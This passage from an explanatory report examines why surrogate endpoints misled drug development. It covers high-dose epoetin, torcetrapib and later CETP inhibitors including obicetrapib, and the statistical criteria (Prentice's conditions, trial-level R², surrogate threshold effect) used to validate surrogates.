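| Non-fatal heart attack | 6 | 4,123 | 1.13 (0.79 to 1.61) |
| Dialysis or transplant | 12 | 7,298 | 1.00 (0.85 to 1.18) |

The evidence on stroke is strong, but most of it comes from TREAT, whose patients had diabetes and were not on dialysis. In the other three trials, the relative risk of stroke was 1.27 (confidence interval 0.73 to 2.23). Higher targets also raise blood pressure and cause clots. Dialysis patients need a permanent access point to their bloodstream. In Besarab's trial, this clotted in 39% of the normal-haematocrit group, about 10 percentage points more than in the other group. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2010) reports more clots in veins and arteries in TREAT.

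An increase in deaths is likely but less certain. Zhou and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.18 (1.02 to 1.37) in trials where both groups took the drug, and 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) in trials that compared it with placebo or no treatment. A few large trials dominate these estimates. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* considered dialysis patients and other patients separately, without TREAT, and found no significant difference in deaths in either group. The trials do rule out the large survival benefit that the observational data had suggested. Whether higher targets cause heart attacks remains unknown.

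### Was it the dose or the count?

In these trials, investigators randomly assigned patients to haemoglobin targets. Patients with a higher target got both more red cells and more of the drug, so a difference between the groups could come from either. If thicker blood caused the strokes, high haemoglobin, the surrogate, was itself dangerous. If the drug damaged blood vessels independently of this thickening, the harm was an off-target effect, and doctors might safely reach the same haemoglobin by other means.

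Several findings suggest that the dose of epoetin, rather than the higher blood counts, caused the harm. Patients in CHOIR's high-target group received nearly twice as much epoetin as the others, 11,215 units a week against 6,276, although their haemoglobin averaged only 12.6 g/dL. In every trial, patients who reached higher counts died no more often than others in their own group, whereas one might expect more deaths among them if high counts were lethal.

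This second argument is weaker than it looks because healthier patients reach higher counts more easily, so their good health could hide harm from the count itself. The same problem affects studies that link high doses to death, because doctors give the most drug to the patients who respond worst, who are sicker to begin with. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) reports that after-the-fact attempts to separate the effects of dose and iron gave conflicting results, and concludes that the mechanism is unproven.

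The FDA's preliminary analysis in 2007 found that a poor response to a given dose predicted cardiovascular events better than the dose did. In CHOIR, poor responders had similar risks whichever target they had been assigned, which is hard to explain if the dose alone caused the harm. *Mortality in dialysis patients may not be associated with ESA dose*, a two-year observational study, also casts doubt on the dose explanation, though it is open to the same confounding.

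The obvious remedy is to randomise the dose itself. *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events, quality* is the 2010 protocol for such a trial in dialysis patients. The trial was too small to settle the question, and its interval for the risk of death ran from 0.64 to 1.52.

A later trial, PIVOTAL, offers indirect evidence. Dialysis patients who received generous intravenous iron needed less epoetin and had fewer deaths and cardiovascular events than patients who received iron only when their levels were low. Babitt, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline for the Management*, caution that the iron, the lower epoetin doses or something else could explain the better outcomes. The result makes iron a less likely cause of the harm in Besarab's trial, where the normal-haematocrit group had received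 more of it. High epoetin doses are a plausible cause, but no trial has shown that high counts are safe when patients reach them on lower doses.

### A surrogate that holds only over part of its range

Haemoglobin was a reasonable guide to treatment in severely anaemic patients, and raising it spared many of them transfusions. It failed as a guide to survival when doctors raised it towards normal. Doctors had little warning of this from the observational data, because those data came from patients on ordinary treatment. In a sample of American dialysis patients from before 1993, only 16% had a haematocrit above 33%, so a target of 42% was well above the levels in most of the data behind it.

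A numerical target also changes how doctors use a drug. At a fixed dose, a patient who responds poorly ends up with lower haemoglobin. A doctor who must reach 13 g/dL keeps raising that patient's dose, so the most drug goes to the people who gain least from it and are already at highest risk. As doctors push harder towards the target, a given rise in haemoglobin becomes less like the rise that helped patients at the start.

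Even at modest levels, blood count has been shown to be a valid surrogate for only some outcomes. Babitt and colleagues report that epoetin and similar drugs reduce transfusions and modestly improve quality of life, but that randomised trials have shown no other benefits. However, the current American label, in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, states that epoetin has not been shown to improve quality of life, fatigue or well-being.

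### How targets and labels changed

Professional targets did not come down after the 1998 trial. An American guideline panel recommended 11 to 12 g/dL in 2000 and raised the upper limit to 13 in 2006, hoping to improve patients' quality of life. CHOIR appeared that November, and the panel returned to 11 to 12 the following year. In March 2007 the FDA used its most prominent kind of warning, a boxed warning, to tell doctors that aiming above 12 g/dL increased the risk of death and serious cardiovascular events. It also removed the recommended target range from the label and told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions. The manufacturers then proposed a target of 11 to 12, citing observational data on survival.

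The FDA tightened its advice again in June 2011, after TREAT. The label now warns against haemoglobin targets above 11 g/dL and states that no trial has identified a target, dose or dosing strategy that avoids the added risks. It advises doctors to start treatment generally only when haemoglobin is below 10 g/dL, and to reduce or interrupt the dose as it approaches 11 in dialysis patients, or once it exceeds 10 in other adults with kidney disease.

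The 2026 international guideline is slightly more permissive. It recommends a target no higher than 11.5 g/dL, usually between 10 and 11.5, and advises doctors to treat iron deficiency first and use the lowest effective dose. An American panel agrees with most of its recommendations in the *KDOQI US Commentary on KDIGO 2026 Anemia Guideline* (2026). Newer pills that prompt the body to make its own erythropoietin raise haemoglobin about as well as the injected drugs. The guideline still recommends the injections over the pills for most patients, because doctors know more about the injections' long-term risks and some trials suggest that the pills cause more cardiovascular events in people not on dialysis.

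## Torcetrapib: better cholesterol, more deaths

Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, improved both cholesterol measurements that doctors use to predict heart disease, but more patients who took it died than patients who didn't. The drug never went on sale, because Pfizer first ran a trial that counted heart attacks and deaths. By contrast, doctors were already giving encainide, flecainide and high doses of epoetin to patients when trials revealed their harm.

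### HDL, LDL and the reasoning behind the drug

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, where it builds up and can cause a heart attack or stroke. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles collect cholesterol from tissues, and much of it ends up in the liver, which can excrete it. Heart attacks are more common in people with high LDL cholesterol and less common in people with high HDL cholesterol. Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, describes the two associations as similarly strong and consistent.

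A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and related particles, so blocking it should raise HDL and lower LDL. In 1990 researchers in Japan described people who had inherited no working CETP and had very high HDL and slightly low LDL. Animal studies also suggested CETP as a target. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021), a review partly written by staff of a company developing such a drug, notes that rabbits have plenty of CETP and easily develop diseased arteries, while rats and mice have none and resist the disease. Blocking CETP in rabbits by several methods, including torcetrapib, reduced the damage to their arteries.

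### The ILLUMINATE trial

Between August 2004 and December 2005, the ILLUMINATE investigators enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them first took atorvastatin, one of the well-established statin drugs, at a dose meant to bring their LDL below 100 mg/dL. The investigators then randomly assigned half to add torcetrapib and half to add a placebo, and planned to follow them for about four and a half years.

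After one year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. But more patients in that group were dying, and the trial ended on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 18 months. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports 93 deaths on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 220 patients who took the drug (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, affected 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.25, interval 1.09 to 1.44). Deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, including infections and cancer, also rose.

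A standard risk calculator would have predicted the opposite. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) applied the Framingham score to several hundred of the trial's patients. The score estimates a patient's risk from cholesterol, blood pressure and similar factors. Over the first three months, the average predicted risk fell from 6.1% to 4.6% on torcetrapib and barely changed on placebo. The score included the rise in blood pressure on torcetrapib, but the improvement in cholesterol outweighed it.

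### Did the molecule cause the harm, or the target?

Researchers first suspected an off-target effect. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by an average of 5.4 points. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium and can damage the heart and blood vessels. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so blocking CETP was not the cause of that rise. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) judged that off-target effects, especially the rise in aldosterone, had probably played an important part in the extra deaths and cardiovascular events.

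The trial's evidence on how the drug killed was mixed. The extra deaths were concentrated among patients whose potassium fell most or whose bicarbonate rose most, both signs of excess aldosterone. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with a larger rise in blood pressure died less often than patients with a smaller one. Neither comparison is randomised, and sicker patients may react differently to torcetrapib, as they did to the arrhythmia drugs and epoetin.

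Williams and colleagues later found that the drug affected far more than blood pressure. Of 986 proteins they measured in stored blood from the trial, 200 had changed after three months on torcetrapib. Many of these are involved in inflammation and immunity, which might help explain the deaths from infection and cancer. A nine-protein risk score that the group had earlier developed on other patients rose by about one percentage point on torcetrapib relative to placebo, close to the actual increase in cardiovascular events. The result is promising, but it comes from a single drug already known to be harmful, and the company that sells the protein test paid for the analysis.

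*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) used genetics to examine which of these protein changes could have caused harm. People inherit different levels of many proteins, so researchers can check whether those born with more of a given protein also have more disease. Four of the changes predicted the rise in blood pressure seen in the trial. Two others predicted more diabetes, but blood sugar control improved on torcetrapib. The method can identify plausible causes of harm, but it also produces false alarms.

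The rival explanation is that the strategy itself was wrong. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reported one version, that blocking CETP made HDL particles work less well. Sviridov writes that later tests in animals and humans did not confirm this. He prefers a simpler possibility, that HDL cholesterol is a sign of healthy cholesterol transport and raising it does nothing by itself. The amount of cholesterol in HDL depends on how fast it enters and how fast it leaves. If HDL is high because tissues are unloading a lot of cholesterol, the arteries may benefit. But CETP inhibitors raise HDL by blocking the main route by which cholesterol leaves it, which in humans carries almost 90% of the cholesterol travelling to the liver. Several studies found that torcetrapib did not increase how much cholesterol people excreted.

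### Was the off-target effect too small?

Sviridov also argues that an off-target effect is highly unlikely to have been large enough to explain the result. He assumes that the fall in LDL should have reduced deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL by another 75%. He puts the actual change at a 25% increase, so an off-target effect would have had to add 125% to the death rate. But the 25% is the increase in cardiovascular events, and deaths rose by 58%. Risk reductions also multiply rather than add. Reductions of 25% and 75% would leave 19% of the original risk, and an off-target effect would have had to multiply that remaining risk more than sixfold, so correcting the arithmetic strengthens his argument.

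But the argument depends on the assumed benefit from HDL. If raising HDL does nothing, an off-target effect only has to outweigh the much smaller benefit of lower LDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues put the benefit of LDL-lowering drugs at about 22% fewer cardiovascular events for each fall of 1 mmol/L, or 39 mg/dL. Patients in ILLUMINATE began with LDL of roughly 100 mg/dL or less, so a 25% fall was at most about 25 mg/dL and should have prevented at most 15% of events. For events to rise by 25% instead, the off-target effect would have had to increase them by a little under half. A five-point rise in blood pressure would not usually increase events that much, but excess aldosterone and changes in the immune system could have contributed.

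Sviridov's calculation is a good argument against the idea that raising HDL with torcetrapib protected patients but side effects hid the benefit. But it does not show that the side effects were harmless. An off-target effect could have caused the extra deaths while the higher HDL did nothing to prevent them.

### What the later drugs showed

Three other companies took CETP inhibitors without torcetrapib's marked effect on blood pressure into large outcome trials. Armitage and colleagues describe the results:

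| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Hazard ratio for cardiovascular events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | up 72% | down 25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | up about 25% | no change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | up 132% | down 37% | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | about 30,000 | doubled | non-HDL down 17 mg/dL | about 0.91 |

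The trials counted slightly different sets of events. Non-HDL cholesterol is all the cholesterol outside HDL, most of it in LDL.

None of the three later drugs increased cardiovascular events as torcetrapib had. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib block CETP strongly, so their trials should have detected any danger from blocking CETP itself. The harm therefore probably came from the torcetrapib molecule.

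The same trials also count against HDL as a surrogate. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without changing LDL, and patients had as many events as on placebo. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, again without benefit. That result is less strange than the drug's 37% fall in LDL makes it look, because apolipoprotein B, a protein that indicates how many LDL and similar particles are in the blood, fell by only 19%. Armitage and colleagues think the true fall in LDL was probably about that size too. They calculate that it should have prevented about 9% of events in a trial that lasted just over two years, which is only slightly outside the trial's confidence interval.

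REVEAL was larger and ran for four years, and anacetrapib reduced major vascular events by 9%. At the usual rate for LDL-lowering drugs, a fall of 17 mg/dL should prevent about 10%, so the doubling of HDL explains almost none of the benefit. The company never applied for approval, partly because anacetrapib builds up in body fat. Researchers could still detect it in some patients' blood two to four years after the last dose.

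Genetic evidence also suggests that raising HDL alone does not prevent heart disease or stroke. In a study of about 150,000 people in China, inherited variants of the CETP gene raised HDL without lowering LDL, and carriers had about the same risk of heart disease and stroke as everyone else (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.91 to 1.04). In North American and British data, CETP variants also lower LDL, and they reduce risk about as much per unit of LDL lowered as variants that mimic statins do.

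### LDL has a better record

Several classes of drugs that lower LDL in different ways have reduced heart attacks and strokes. Statins block an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol, and bempedoic acid blocks another enzyme in the same process. Ezetimibe reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove LDL from the blood. After a large outcome trial, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee backed a claim that bempedoic acid reduces cardiovascular events, according to the company announcement *CHMP Issues Positive Opinions For Both Bempedoic Acid And The Bempedoic Acid* (Daiichi Sankyo and Esperion, 2024).

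This variety matters more than the number of trials. If only statins had worked, their benefit might have come from something they do besides lowering LDL. Unrelated drugs are much less likely to all have a second, hidden benefit in proportion to how far they lower LDL.

LDL has still failed as a surrogate for particular drugs. Torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter but increased deaths. Niacin, a vitamin that in large doses lowers LDL and raises HDL, did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths in two large trials when patients took it with a statin. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* suggests that an off-target effect may have cancelled niacin's benefit, though this is speculation.

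### Obicetrapib, approved before its outcome trial

A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is now a test of how reliably lower LDL predicts clinical benefit for drugs in this class. In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) committee recommended it for adults whose LDL stays too high on other treatment. EMA's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists its benefit as lower LDL and does not mention fewer heart attacks. The European Commission approved it in September. The company must still submit the final results of its outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to a summary of a company filing, secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). Britain approved the drug on 26 November. MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026)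 reports that LDL fell by 36% and 33%, compared with placebo, in two trials that each lasted a year.

PREVAIL has 9,541 participants and had reported no results by early December 2026. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company expected to have interim results in the first quarter of 2027 and, if the trial continues after that, to complete it by the end of the year. Executives called the trends so far encouraging because patients had fewer events than expected in the second year. But these figures combine the drug and placebo groups, so they can't show whether obicetrapib was responsible.

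The year-long trials offer only weak evidence on heart attacks and strokes. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled two of them, with 2,884 patients. Events were less common on obicetrapib, but only 123 patients had one, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid-lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk*. With so few, the 95% interval for the relative risk runs from about 30% below the estimate to about 45% above it, too wide to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Both regulators also list high blood pressure among the common side effects. The lists don't show how much more common it was on the drug than on placebo, but after torcetrapib, its inclusion is an obvious reason to wait for PREVAIL.

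### How far the evidence carries over to a new mechanism

Anyone who judges a new drug by a surrogate assumes, first, that changing the surrogate changes the outcome and, second, that the drug does nothing else that matters as much. Evidence from other drugs can support the first assumption. For LDL this evidence is strong, because drugs that lower it through different mechanisms gave similar benefits. HDL never had such evidence. It was thought to be protective because of comparisons between people with naturally high and low levels, and raising it with drugs did not bring the expected benefit.

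Older drugs provide very little evidence about the second assumption. Forty years of statin trials could not have revealed that torcetrapib raises aldosterone. Even drugs with the same target can have different effects, as torcetrapib and anacetrapib did, so anacetrapib's modest success does not prove that obicetrapib is safe.

If a drug is expected to prevent 10% of heart attacks and strokes, a side effect that raises them by little more than 10% would cancel the gain. Before REVEAL, the makers of anacetrapib ran a trial in 1,623 patients designed to rule out a 25% increase in cardiovascular events, the increase seen with torcetrapib in ILLUMINATE. That trial could detect harm as large as torcetrapib's, but to find out whether anacetrapib did more good than harm, the REVEAL investigators had to follow about 30,000 people for four years.

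## How a surrogate is tested, and how it can mislead

Encainide, flecainide, torcetrapib and high doses of epoetin each improved a measurement that predicted survival, but all harmed patients. Since the late 1980s, biostatisticians have tried to work out when such a measurement can stand in for survival, and what evidence would prove that it can.

### Four patterns of failure

Fleming and DeMets explained the failures with causal diagrams in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). DeMets reprints a version of these diagrams in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. In its ideal case, the disease changes the surrogate, which changes the outcome, and the treatment acts only on this single chain. Four other diagrams show ways reality can differ.

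The surrogate may not be part of how the disease does harm. A growing prostate tumour raises the blood level of a protein called PSA and also causes symptoms and death, so PSA predicts how patients will fare. But a drug that lowered PSA without affecting the tumour would not help patients.

A disease may also harm people through several mechanisms, while the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate measures. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. The first vaccine produced more of two antibodies that researchers considered important, but it prevented 58% of cases, while the second prevented 85%. The second probably did better because it also triggered immune responses to other parts of the bacterium.

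A treatment may work in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells fail to kill certain bacteria. The drug interferon cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing in laboratory tests. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, to keep a trial in children small and short. If they had used it, they would probably have rejected an effective drug.

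Finally, the treatment may have off-target effects, which in this scheme are the only way the death rate can rise while the surrogate improves. In the other patterns, the treatment does nothing, does less than people hoped, or does more than the surrogate suggests.

Fleming and Powers attribute the failures of the heart drugs, epoetin and torcetrapib to off-target effects. This explanation fits encainide and flecainide well, since they slowed the heart's electrical impulse, which could harm patients however many extra beats the drugs suppressed. But extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, so even a harmless drug that suppressed them might have saved few lives. Torcetrapib had the same two problems, because it had the off-target effect of raising aldosterone, and HDL cholesterol was probably not on the causal path to heart disease.

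Epoetin is harder to classify, because nobody knows whether the dose or the blood count harmed patients. If the blood count did, none of the four diagrams fits, because none covers a surrogate whose rise helps patients up to a point and harms them beyond it.

The diagrams also leave out timing. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. In an early trial, reteplase restored good blood flow in more patients than alteplase at 60 minutes (51% against 37%) and 90 minutes (60% against 45%). But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% died within 30 days on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. Looking back at the early trial, Fleming and Powers note that reteplase had restored good flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

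### The surrogate paradox in numbers

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but makes those outcomes worse. In an invented example, 10% of patients with a marker die, compared with 4% of patients without it, and a drug cuts the share of patients with the marker from 80% to 20%.

| | Placebo | Drug with no off-target effect | Drug that adds 5 points of risk |
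|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths among patients with the marker | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths among patients without it | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Deaths overall | 8.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |

If the drug does nothing else, deaths fall from 8.8% to 5.2%. If it also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, deaths rise to 10.2%. The marker still predicts a 6-point difference in the risk of death in both arms.

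The drug removes the marker from 60 of every 100 patients. If this also removes all of the extra risk that goes with the marker, each of those 60 patients has a 6-point lower risk of death, and the drug prevents 3.6 deaths. It then causes more deaths than it prevents if its off-target effect adds more than 3.6 points of risk across all 100 patients. If half of the 6-point gap exists only because patients with the marker were sicker to begin with, that threshold drops to 1.8 points. If the whole gap exists for that reason, any off-target harm makes the drug harmful on balance.

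Even the treated patients who lost the marker die slightly more often than the average patient on placebo. A doctor who saw only treated patients would think the drug was working, because 9% of those who lost the marker die, compared with 15% of those who kept it. A trial with fewer than 20 patients in each arm could easily detect the drug's effect on the marker, but it would need about 6,900 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in deaths.

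### Prentice's conditions

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition in 1989. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, restate it. An endpoint is a surrogate, for a given treatment, if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint, and let P(T|S) mean the probability of each outcome among patients with a given surrogate value. Prentice's conditions are then:

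- P(S|Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- P(T|Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint.
- P(T|S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- P(T|S,Z) = P(T|S): among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment and those on placebo have the same outcomes.

The last condition does most of the work, because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. When it holds for a marker that patients either have or lack, the drug's effect on deaths is simply one difference multiplied by another:

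[P(death | marker) − P(death | no marker)] × [P(marker | drug) − P(marker | placebo)]

In the invented example, the predicted effect is 6 points times −60%, or 3.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients. With the off-target effect, 4% of patients without the marker die on placebo and 9% die on the drug, so the condition fails and the formula predicts a benefit that doesn't exist.

Something like this happened in a sodium fluoride trial that DeMets describes. Fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, and women with denser bones normally have fewer fractures. But among 202 women with osteoporosis, those on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. Fluoride probably made bone more brittle, so bone of a given density was no longer as strong.

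### Why the key condition is hard to verify

Investigators would have to prove that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value do not differ on the true endpoint. A trial that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and Molenberghs answer that this works only when the treatment has an overwhelmingly clear effect on the true endpoint, which is rare.

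*The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) reports that progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, explained 51% of a treatment's effect on survival in advanced colorectal cancer, with a 95% interval from −497% to 599%. In ovarian cancer the estimate was 134%, so the quantity isn't really a proportion.

Violations can also be large enough to invalidate a conclusion and still go undetected. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) studied this in online experiments, where companies have far more data than doctors do. Chen used early customer behaviour in a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers to predict the campaign's effect on a later outcome. The estimate was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A check designed to catch the problem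 flagged it in 11% of runs. The same check did detect a similar violation in a dataset of 14 million users.

Comparing patients who have the same surrogate value also introduces bias, because it adjusts for the surrogate statistically rather than holding it fixed in an experiment. Suppose a patient on a drug and a patient on placebo finish a trial with equally good blood counts. The first needed the drug to get there, so he was probably sicker at the start. If he then does worse, the drug may not be to blame. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that Prentice's conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

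Fleming and Powers write that researchers could in theory use a full understanding of the disease and of everything the treatment does to argue that a surrogate meets the condition, but that they rarely understand either well enough. The condition is also specific to each treatment, so a surrogate that satisfies it for one drug may fail it for another.

### Other routes to the paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the formal definitions statisticians had proposed. A drug may therefore not help even if it improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome.

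*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises the three ways a surrogate can mislead that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out in 2013. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The surrogate and the outcome may be linked only because they share a common cause. Or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

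A common cause can produce the paradox even when the drug has no off-target effect. Suppose that thick blood is slightly dangerous, but that healthier patients naturally have higher blood counts. Patients with higher counts will then live longer in every group studied, yet a drug that raises the count will kill some patients by thickening their blood. This may be part of what happened with epoetin.

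The question about different people is less intuitive, so here is another invented example. Of 1,000 patients, 700 have a marker that is harmless to them, and their death rate is 5% with or without it. The other 300 lack the marker and also die at a rate of 5%, but would die at a rate of 15% if they acquired it. A drug removes the marker from the 700 and causes it in the 300. The share of patients with the marker falls from 70% to 30%, but deaths rise from 50 to 80, even though having the marker is harmful on average across all 1,000 patients.

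An average can also hide changes at the extremes. Buyse and Molenberghs give an invented example of a surrogate with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have a bad outcome, whether or not they are treated. The treatment raises the share of patients at the best level from 10% to 30%, but it also raises the share at the worst level from 30% to 50%. These changes cancel out, so 56% of patients have a bad outcome in both groups.

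*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out a reversal. First, patients with better surrogate values must have better outcomes. Second, the share of patients who exceed any given surrogate level must be at least as high with treatment as without it. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The third condition is easier to satisfy than Prentice's key condition because it allows the treatment to have benefits beyond its effect on the surrogate. But Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that investigators can check such conditions only in a trial that measured the true endpoint, where they already know whether the treatment helped.

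A surrogate that correctly predicts whether a drug helps can still mislead doctors about which patients to treat. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when only some patients can be treated, choosing them by their expected gain on the surrogate can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a drug improves a marker by 10 points in half of patients and extends their lives by one month, while in the other half it improves the marker by 5 points and extends their lives by six months. If a clinic can treat only half its patients and picks those whose marker would improve most, they gain one month each, whereas patients chosen at random would gain an average of three and a half months.

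### Comparing trials as well as patients

Buyse and Molenberghs distinguished two kinds of association that earlier work had conflated. The association is individual-level if patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes, and trial-level if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Only the trial-level association directly indicates whether to trust the surrogate for a new drug. In the normal haematocrit trial, patients with higher haematocrit lived longer in both groups, but the higher target made outcomes worse.

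One trial can't establish a trial-level association. As Molenberghs puts it, that would mean fitting a line to a single point. The later version of the method therefore pools many trials. For each patient in trial i, the model is:

S = μSᵢ + αᵢZ + error

T = μTᵢ + βᵢZ + error

Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial and βᵢ its effect on the true endpoint. The individual-level R² measures how closely the two error terms go together, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ between trials that the surrogate results explain. Molenberghs gives these examples:

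| Disease | Surrogate | True endpoint | Individual-level R² (95% interval) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Sight at 6 months | Sight at 1 year | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.59) | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.86) |
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.90) | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.62) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.72) |

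The macular degeneration figures come from a single trial of interferon in 190 patients, with its 36 centres treated as separate trials. Vision at six months correctly predicted that patients on interferon would do worse than those on placebo at a year. At six months, 54% of patients on interferon had lost at least two lines on the eye chart, compared with 37% on placebo. At a year, 54% on interferon had lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. But every centre gave the same drug, so the trial can't show whether vision at six months would reliably predict the one-year effect of a different drug.

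Results for one class of drug often don't carry over to another. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) cites a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release the immune system to attack tumours. The correlation between the drugs' effect on progression-free survival and their effect on survival was 0.42 (interval 0.04 to 0.81), an R² of only about 0.18. For tumour shrinkage the correlation was 0.57. Many doctors trusted tumour shrinkage as a measure because patients whose tumours shrink do live longer than patients whose tumours don't.

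Blood pressure has passed a much harder test, but it is a good surrogate for only some outcomes. Fleming and Powers describe the evidence an FDA advisory committee saw in 2005, which came from randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. The analysts examined five classes of blood pressure drug separately, in case each had its own off-target effects. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, its effect on heart attacks and deaths less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly.

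A drug can be unsafe even when the trial-level R² is high, because R² measures how closely the trials fit a line, not where that line crosses zero. Suppose every drug in a class caused 5 extra deaths per 100 patients, as in the earlier example, but also prevented 0.6 deaths per 100 for each 10-point fall in the share of patients with the marker. The trials would lie exactly on a line, with an R² of 1. A drug that cut the share with the marker from 80% to zero would still cause 0.2 extra deaths per 100.

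### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint with a stated confidence, usually 95%. To find it, analysts fit a line through the earlier trials, draw a band around it wide enough to contain most new trials, and look for the point where the whole band first lies on the side of benefit.

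Suppose that in past trials each 10-point fall in the share of patients with a marker prevented 0.6 deaths per 100, and that the true effects varied around this line with a standard deviation of 1 death per 100. The prediction band then extends about 2 deaths per 100 either side of the line, and a new drug must cut the marker by about 33 points before a benefit is reasonably certain. If the standard deviation were 2, the threshold would be about 65 points. A drug that cut the marker by 60 points would be predicted to prevent 3.6 deaths per 100 in both cases, but it would pass only in the first.

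Larger trials reduce only part of this uncertainty. In Molenberghs's formula, the variance of the prediction has three parts. The first comes from measuring the new drug's effect on the surrogate, the second comes from estimating the line, and the third equals (1 − R²) times the variance of the true effects. Adding patients or trials does not remove the third part.

The calculation also depends on the new drug resembling the old ones, so a threshold based on statin trials could not have reflected torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

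### How many surrogates pass

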